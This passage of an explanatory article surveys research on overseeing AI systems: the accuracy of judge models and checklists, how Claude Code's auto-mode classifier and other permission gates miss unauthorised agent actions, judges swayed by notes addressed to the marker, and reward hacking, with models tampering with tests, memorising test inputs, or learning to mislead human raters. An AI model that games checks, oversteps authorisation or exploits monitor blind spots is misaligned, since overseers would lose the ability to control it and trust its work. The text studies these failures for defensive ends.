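|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 71.8% | 81.1% | 57.3% | 71.0% |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 75.2% | 85.0% | 64.3% | 77.3% |
| d1-ultra | 87.6% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 81.0% |
| DReX-Max | 88.3% | 87.8% | 87.0% | 84.7% |

Among the five strongest models, the checklist produced only one significant improvement on any test. This fits the earlier finding that splitting up 22 marking questions helped a small model but did little for stronger ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the checklist version also stopped the models from seeing the responses side by side.

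Checklists gave no model a significant improvement on JudgeBench, where the judge has to tell a correct answer to a hard question from an incorrect one. Kev-4B went from 66.6% to 68.3%. One of the general questions was whether the response was correct, and answering that is no easier than the original task.

A reference answer helped much more. When GPT-5.6 solved each problem first and the decision model only had to check whether a response agreed with that solution, Kev-4B's accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 88.0%. Eleven of the 14 models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, close to the 94.7% that the much more expensive Claude Opus 5.5 scored without a reference. The decision model's job was simpler this time, but only because a stronger model had done the hard part. An overseer with nothing stronger than the system under review can't get such a reference. On RewardBench 2, reference answers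 made the two strongest decision models less accurate, perhaps because many of its requests have no single right answer.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two decision models with three of the cheaper language models from large developers. RiceChem consists of students' chemistry answers, and the judge says whether an answer contains a particular point. HealthBench consists of chatbot replies to health questions, and the judge says whether a reply does what a criterion requires. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human markers:

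| Judge | RiceChem | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| Decider | 80.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% |

The decision models did about as well as the language models at a tiny fraction of the cost. Jev marked all 5,003 items in the study, including those from seven other sets, for about six cents, while the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. (Cheap doesn't necessarily mean small. Decider has 27 billion parameters.)

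Each of the five judges disagreed with the human markers on roughly a fifth to a third of these yes/no questions. Some of the disagreements are probably the markers' mistakes or matters of opinion. Still, if a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every item on a five-item list right only about 33% of the time.

### The content of the list matters most

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge model that seems too lenient or too strict is itself at fault. They made up 12 cloud computing systems, each with two planted security problems, and wrote reports about them. Some reports were correct, while others missed a problem, invented one, put one in the wrong place or exaggerated one. The judge could compare each report with a full inventory of the system.

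With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the results depended almost entirely on what the researchers told it to check:

| Instructions to the judge | Correct reports passed | Reports with a missing problem caught |
|---|---|---|
| Give an overall verdict | 100% | 0% |
| Answer six hand-written questions | 95.8% | 100% |
| Answer 12 questions written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% | 100% |

With the open verdict, every incomplete report passed, apparently because the instructions didn't mention completeness. Nearly all the correct reports failed under the AI-written list, because a report had to pass every item and the list included requirements that weren't part of the task, such as advice on how to fix the problem.

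Changing the judge made much less difference. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three judges, and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports with the hand-written list and at most 4.2% with the AI-written one. In a later comparison, the three models gave the same answer to at least 97% of the individual questions. These results are encouraging for the use of weaker overseers, although all three models come from the same company and the inventory already contained the facts they needed.

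Format usually mattered little as well. Writing the same questions as a paragraph, or scoring each from 1 to 5, changed the pass rate by a few points. The exception was RAGTruth, a set of answers based on source documents, where people had marked the answers that contained unsupported claims. The judge passed only 41% of the good answers when given ten yes/no questions, but 75% when given the same ten as a paragraph. With separate questions, one doubtful inference was enough to fail an answer that the judge would otherwise have accepted.

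The rule for combining the answers can matter more than the wording of the questions. For another AI-written list, allowing one "no" raised the pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4%, while having a model reword the questions three times left the rate at 5.6%. However, the looser rule also accepts any bad report whose fault only one question detects.

A developer could easily miss that a list is too strict. That list also caught 98.6% of the flawed reports, so on a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, its verdicts are 89% accurate. If half the reports are flawed, its accuracy is 52%, about the same as tossing a coin.

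The hand-written list had a coverage gap. The person who wrote it knew which problems the researchers had planted, but when the researchers added one more real problem to each system, the list caught none of the 12 reports that left it out. Another version of the list caught all 12 because it included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. Claude Opus had added this question after seeing 36 reports already labelled pass or fail. It also learned from those labels to drop most of the unnecessary requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to about 83%.

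Improvements like these can disappear when a model edits the list without labels. In two trials, Opus reviewed the improved list for gaps and ambiguity over four rounds. It deleted the open question in nearly every system, calling it vague in one note. The list then caught only 25% of the reports with an unexpected omission in one trial and 8% in the other.

Asgari and colleagues also worked out which questions were useful by dividing the credit for a catch, or the blame for a false alarm, equally among the questions that failed the report. If only one question fails a flawed report, deleting that question would let the report through. Of the 186 questions that models deleted while reviewing their lists, 78 had been the only one to catch some flawed report, and only two had any share in failing a correct one. A company can reduce this risk by letting a model delete or merge questions but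 not add or tighten them, and by testing each revision on labelled examples. Deleting and merging did no damage on the security reports, but reduced accuracy somewhat on one of the two other sets of texts.

### Reviewing an agent's actions

A trusted monitor is an AI model, usually a weaker one, that developers believe to be safe and use to review the actions of a stronger model they trust less. Research broadly supports using trusted monitors to flag suspicious actions for blocking or closer review, but not relying on them alone.

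The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does a similar job in everyday use, though Anthropic tuned it mainly for agents that overstep by accident. The March 2026 version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic narrowed its task. The agent can always read files and edit those in the project folder, so the classifier reviews only other actions, such as shell commands. It decides whether each action breaks any of about 20 rules, such as the one against deleting large amounts of stored data, and if so, whether the user authorised it.

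The classifier also receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read. The agent therefore can't talk the classifier into approving something, and hidden instructions in a web page never reach it. Such text can sway judge models. In Subramanian's tests, nine of the 14 decision models reversed between 17% and 49% of their correct verdicts when the worse of two answers ended with a note addressed to the marker.

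The classifier got worse at recognising agents that overstepped when Anthropic showed it more information. It missed the fewest when it saw only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

Each review has up to two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reviews it again and reasons before deciding.

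| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | False alarm | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Miss | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Miss | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would catch about nine of the ten dangerous ones and raise about 850 false alarms. Both stages together would catch about eight and raise about 40 false alarms. Few developers would accept 850 interruptions to catch one more dangerous action. The remaining false alarms cause little disruption, because the agent receives the reason for the block and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and involve the user.

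In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, if a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) and the agent overwrites the project's history, the classifier might identify this as destructive but still treat the user's words as permission. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

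By August 2026 Anthropic had decided that the classifier needed more facts. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier information such as whether a code repository was public and whether there was unsaved work that a command might destroy. The software can look up these facts directly, without relying on the agent's explanations.

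### Why the error rates differ so much

An independent test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target often isn't. For example, one user asks the agent to cancel old jobs on a shared computer, where the list also includes other people's jobs with similar names. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent.

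The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of these through (81.0%), including 51 edits to files in the project folder, which its classifier does not review. The classifier reviewed the other 91 unauthorised actions and missed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it reviewed (31.9%).

Some edits go unreviewed, which leaves a gap in coverage. Anthropic exempts them from review because developers can normally see and undo changes to their code. But in AmPermBench, the project folder also contained the records of jobs and stored data, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the record instead. How often this happens in practice depends on how many companies keep live records next to their code.

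The 70.3% must have a different explanation, because the classifier did review those actions. A command that sends a password to an unknown website looks wrong on its own, but a command that cancels a job looks routine and is wrong only if the job belongs to somebody else. The agent can run a command to find out who owns a job, but the classifier isn't shown the result. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback of narrowing the input. If a user never named a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

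The dangerous actions in the tests also came from different sources. Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 selected actions, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a rate on production traffic. Employees had refused the 52 actions or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. With only 52 cases, the true rate for similar actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The experiment with hired testers used commands designed to be clearly dangerous, and the classifier missed 11% of them.

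The false alarm rate also depends on the test set. Most of what a developer's agent does is obviously harmless, so 0.4% is a plausible figure for ordinary work. In AmPermBench, the authorised actions closely resemble the unauthorised ones, so making the classifier stricter will block more of both. The classifier therefore has no single error rate. A company that mostly writes new code should expect results closer to Anthropic's, while AmPermBench's are more relevant to a company whose agents manage shared systems.

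### Showing the checker what a command does

The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do, as with "python3 setup.py" earlier. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that first runs each command in a sealed-off environment. It then gives an AI approver a short report of what happened, such as which files changed and whether the command read any passwords. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the environment to its earlier state.

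For one test, the researchers wrote 102 tasks in which a normal-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task was paired with a harmless one that had the same request and command. They tested the approver with and without the report, then repeated this with a weaker model.

| Approver | Evidence | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
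| Main model | The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Weaker model | Conversation and command | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker model | The same, plus observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Without the report, both models blocked more than half of the harmless twins because they had no way to tell them from the dangerous tasks. With the report, both blocked almost none of them, but only the main model also prevented more harm. The weaker model let through slightly more harm than before, though a difference of eight tasks could be chance. The report made the weaker model less likely to block tasks in general, but no better at recognising a harmful change when the report showed one.

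The main model did best when it saw only the command and its effects, without the conversation. Harm then fell to 1.0%, and the model blocked no harmless twins. Anthropic found that a classifier needs the user's messages, but in these tasks no user had asked for the files to be deleted. If some had, the approver would have needed to know.

Running a command in a trial first also has limits. Software can't take back an email or a bank transfer, so the trial has to run without a real network connection. A malicious program might behave well until the trial is over, and neither of the tests that Wu, Chen and colleagues ran included an attacker who tried this.

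### When does a verifier need to be stronger?

Much of the research on oversight looks for ways to make up for a weak verifier. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) asked whether a verifier needs to be strong or only different from the model it checks. In March 2026, they reported tests on seven small models from five families. One model answered a question, a second read the answer, and Gorbett and Jana measured how unlikely the answer was under the second model's predictions.

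For an answer that the second model processes as a single unit, such as "1942", the surprise score is 1 divided by the probability that model assigned to it. The score is 50 if the probability was 2%, and 1.25 if it was 80%. For longer answers, the score is a kind of average over the parts. A useful score should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so the researchers measured how often a randomly picked wrong answer scored higher than a randomly picked right one. Guessing would get 50%.

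On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, the average was 73%, compared with 59% for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. Using a second model much better than the first made no clear difference. The best results came from pairs of similar size from different families. When Qwen-7B checked the similar-sized OLMo-7B, the figure was 90%, compared with 84% when it checked a Qwen model a fourteenth of its size. Models from different families seem to be confidently wrong about different questions.

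On TriviaQA, where a model has to produce a fact instead of choosing from a list, a stronger verifier did help. Pairs with a large gap in ability averaged 78%, compared with 59% for pairs with a small gap. A verifier the same size as the model it checks may lack the same facts.

Gorbett and Jana's study is less encouraging for weaker overseers than it first appears, because in every pair the verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked. Qwen-7B, for example, answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with OLMo-7B's 56%. Asking the verifier whether an answer was correct, which looks like the simplest check, did little better than guessing on three of the four sets of questions. Having the verifier answer the question itself and comparing the two answers worked far better, reaching 90% on school maths problems, but this requires the verifier to do the whole task.

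A verifier can also be weak because it answers without reasoning first. Subramanian tested Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model of the same size as the decision model Kev-4B. It got 65.6% of JudgeBench right without reasoning, about the same as Kev-4B, and 84.0% with reasoning. With reasoning, a typical judgement took nearly two minutes on a laptop, compared with less than a second for Kev-4B. If nobody is waiting for the answer, a small model that reasons may be good enough to use instead of a larger one. Decision models also did worse on long texts, where even the strongest were 10 to 12 percentage points behind GPT-5.6.

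### When every judge makes the same mistake

If one judge model isn't reliable enough, a company might ask several and take a vote. That helps only if the models make different mistakes, as the cut-off column in the refund table showed for people. Rao and Callison-Burch expected decision models and language models to make different mistakes, because decision models return only probabilities while language models reason before they answer.

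The main test of whether other models repeat Jev's mistakes used Jev's 12 most confident wrong marks from each of the seven sets in which judges give graded marks to essays, conversations and answers. The three language models gave the same wrong mark 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. Decider did so 86.5% of the time, compared with an expected 48%. HealthBench showed a similar pattern. More expensive models from the same three developers still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident mistakes.

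Voting therefore achieved little, and no panel of judges reliably beat the most accurate single judge. Letting a decision model handle the easy cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model didn't improve accuracy much either. Even with the best cut-off chosen in hindsight, and the same three language models as the second judge, this gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. It did save money, often costing less than half as much as the best language model. Subramanian found the same kind of benefit on LLMBar, where a decision model that passed 17% of cases to Claude Opus 5.5 matched the accuracy of using Opus for everything.

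Earlier research suggests that this problem will grow. Rao and Callison-Burch cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. They also cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Gorbett and Jana got good results with models from different families, but those models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models. If the judges tend to miss the same errors as the system under review, their unanimous approval is weak evidence that the work is good.

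Some of these shared mistakes may not be mistakes. In the sets with several human markers, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the markers had disagreed. Unclear marking instructions may also explain some of the errors. In a set of essays by people learning English, human markers gave the top two levels 36% of the time, while Jev and the three language models each gave them at most 4.2% of the time. The human markers may have followed conventions that weren't in the written criteria, such as how many small errors a good essay can contain. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest testing this by showing the judges sample essays for each level. If the judges' marks then line up with the human ones, the problem was in the instructions.

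## What happens when a model is trained to pass the check?

Most of the judge models' error rates in the previous section were measured on work from models that had not been trained against that judge. Such training can change the rates, because a model rewarded for every "yes" also learns to produce work the judge approves by mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

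Suppose an AI system can write any number of versions of the refund change, and a judge model marks each one out of 10. On average, 89 versions in 100 are mediocre and deserve a 5, ten are good and deserve an 8, and one is bad and deserves a 2. The judge marks the mediocre and good versions correctly, but the bad one looks unusually thorough and gets a 10. The judge is therefore right about 99% of versions. The company asks for several versions and keeps the one with the highest mark:

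| Versions to choose from | Average mark of the winner | Average mark it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Choosing from ten versions helps because one of them is usually good. With 100 versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one is bad, and a bad one always gets the highest mark and is chosen. Training has a similar effect because it also favours the answers with the highest marks.

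Short, fixed lists are especially easy to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list that always includes an item on whether the answer is well organised. A model can satisfy this item on every question by opening with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains, and training reinforces the habit at every step. If the list is short, the model has few such habits to learn and is not penalised for neglecting anything the list leaves out.

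### Checklists as rewards

Checklists can still be useful in training. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, created checklists for 130,000 instructions people had given to chatbots. For each instruction, they collected answers of varying quality and had a language model list the ways an answer could fail. A judge model then scored pairs of answers on each item, with help from a small program when an item could be checked exactly, such as the number of commas. Training a small model to prefer the higher-scoring answers improved its results on all five tests, by 3 to 6 points on three of them. None of the alternatives they tried, such as asking the same judge for one overall score, improved all five.

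Even so, initial experiments showed signs of gaming, with models sometimes writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added an item to every list to check whether the response addressed the request directly. Their method also gave the model little chance to explore, because it learned from answers it had generated before training began. Much of the later work scores the model's new answers at every training step, so the model can learn what the judge gets wrong.

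*Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used checklists to grade models' reasoning, in addition to rewarding their final answers. In head-to-head comparisons, the five models trained this way beat versions trained without the checklists, with win rates about 8 to 11 percentage points higher than their loss rates. One OpenAI model wrote the checklists and another judged the comparisons, so some of the gain could reflect preferences the two models share.

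To separate real gains from apparent ones, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger models that played no part in it. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either the weak judge GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria. During training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just started to mark as met, and measured how often all three panel members disagreed:

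| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the model's new passes came from execution errors by the judge. The judge often accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or gave credit for a claim the answer never made. The stronger judge made these kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

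A better judge didn't fix the gaps in what the lists covered, though. The panel preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of questions when it marked medical answers against the lists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the lists was for including something, and about 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may explain the result, since it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. They ran each training set-up only once, and the panel could also consistently miss some problems.

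In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known weakness in the judge to see whether a model would find it. The model earned a bonus if its answers had an irrelevant feature, such as praising themselves, while the researchers kept a separate score without the bonus. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478 of training, so a short trial run could have missed the problem. The model tended to find a feature sooner if the feature was already more common in good answers. In the worst case, a model trained on health questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a health test, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

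### Code that passes the tests

Self-praise doesn't change the result of a software test, but a program can pass its tests without doing its job. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a relatively small file reader to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and revise their code until it passed. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination, as the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

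Every model passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for weaker models. The largest gaps grew with the size of the task. The gap that only one run in ten exceeded rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had only memorised the inputs of the visible tests.

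The researchers count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which is probably too strong. As *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, a model that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones hasn't necessarily exploited the tests. It may have tried honestly and failed to make its features work together. An overseer who relies on the visible tests accepts bad code in either case.

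*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) gives clearer evidence of cheating. The team trained coding models on real bug fixes and rewarded them for passing tests. Some models found the published solution or tampered with the tests instead of fixing the bug. The team then removed training tasks whose tests didn't match the instructions and added a monitor that checked how the model reached its solution. On three sets of programming problems, the share solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If these two figures cover all the solved problems, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so someone watching only the pass rate would have thought the safeguards had made the model worse.

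### Training on human approval

Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots to produce answers that people are likely to approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this makes answers more accurate or only more convincing in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to answer questions about long passages, using rewards based on human judgements, and trained another model to write programs. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

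| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass all of the tests that participants wrote.

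In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems with the experiment. The system that assigned the rewards for the question task was never given the passage, so it couldn't tell whether an answer was right. The model being trained got only the beginning of the passage, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the first row of the table with the full passages, a newer model and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened passages, although accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

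The critics didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting long texts is common, and that they withheld the passage from the reward system to imitate people who have no time to check it. Many weaker overseers are in that position, but the original paper didn't mention these conditions and presented the training as standard practice. The question-answering results are best treated as evidence about what happens when rewards are assigned without access to the facts, and are much weaker evidence about ordinary training. The critics accept that optimising for approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say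 this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

### Paying a model to fool its overseer

A model may perform well under an oversight method because the method is sound, or because the model hasn't yet found the method's weaknesses. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a tougher test, which rewards the model for finding those weaknesses. The researchers choose a task for which a reference overseer can work out the true score. The model's reward is the score a flawed overseer gives it, plus a bonus that grows the more that score exceeds the true one. The sneaky prover in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment had a similar incentive.

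The task was a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The model gave a one-word clue, and a fixed guessing program picked words in order of similarity to the clue until it picked a forbidden one. The true score was the number of correct words picked before that. The overseers were programs with deliberate flaws. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four forbidden words, and a biased one underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue. In some runs, a second model acted as a critic, pointing out forbidden words that the guesser was likely to pick.

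| Oversight | Overseer's flaw | True score without the bonus | True score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Overseer alone | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Overseer with critic | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Overseer with critic | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

With the bonus, the negligent overseer working alone gave the model an average score of 4.00 when it deserved 1.73. The critic prevented this by pointing out the words the overseer would have ignored. But the critic couldn't correct a biased overseer, who might misjudge a criticism even after seeing it.

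The result is good if the true score stays high even though the model is rewarded for fooling the overseer. It is acceptable if the true score falls and the overseer notices, because the overseer can then reject the model. But a good result may only mean that the model didn't search hard enough for ways to fool the overseer. With the critic and the biased overseer, the trained model reduced the true score only to 2.40, whereas a simple program that generated many random clues and picked the one with the highest reward reduced it to 1.16. The method also requires a task with a known true score, so developers have to assume that the result carries over to tasks where nobody can supply one.

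### Remedies and what they cost

Using a random subset of the criteria at each training step takes little extra work and helps a little. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step and scored the results with a stronger judge. For their largest model, leaving out half raised the average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when they used every criterion.

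Their mathematics suggests why the decline continued. When a criterion is left out, neither a trick that satisfies it nor an honest way of satisfying it earns anything. The trick therefore keeps the same average advantage over honest work, although that advantage becomes less regular. Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria require the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both are missing only 25% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together improved the results. Leaving out 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than using them all.

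Keeping a good check out of training may help more. In the same science experiment, the model trained on every criterion reached 67.5 on the stronger judge's marks before it declined. A developer who followed those marks and stopped at the peak would have had a much better model than one who used random criteria and kept going. This comparison is a little generous, because the peak is known only in hindsight. The stronger judge also cost about 20 times as much per word, so it was used only every 20 steps. A company that picks the best of hundreds of models by their held-out scores also selects for that judge's mistakes.

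Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the criteria, then measured how much less likely the same answers were when it couldn't. In every run, this difference stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of when the panel's scores stopped rising.

*SpecBench* supports hidden tests as a way to find bad code, but it didn't examine whether using them in training produces better code. Hidden tests take extra work to write, and they must check only what the specification already requires. They also gradually lose their value if developers tell the agent which ones it failed.

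The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep updating their checks. The fall in cheating it reports is good evidence for adding a monitor, though a stronger model might learn to get around the monitor too. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing checklists before training, since methods such as random selection leave the checklists' defects in place. Both approaches require someone to find the defects, and revisions can do harm. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, a model that edited a checklist without labelled examples deleted the question that caught unexpected omissions.

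Some checks, such as Freivalds' test for matrix products, limit the chance of a false pass no matter how much the model is trained, but they cover only exact claims. If a person or judge model carries out the check, the limit also depends on their minimum accuracy across everything the AI system might show them. GPT-4o-mini's 83% agreement with the panel before training would have been a poor estimate of that minimum.
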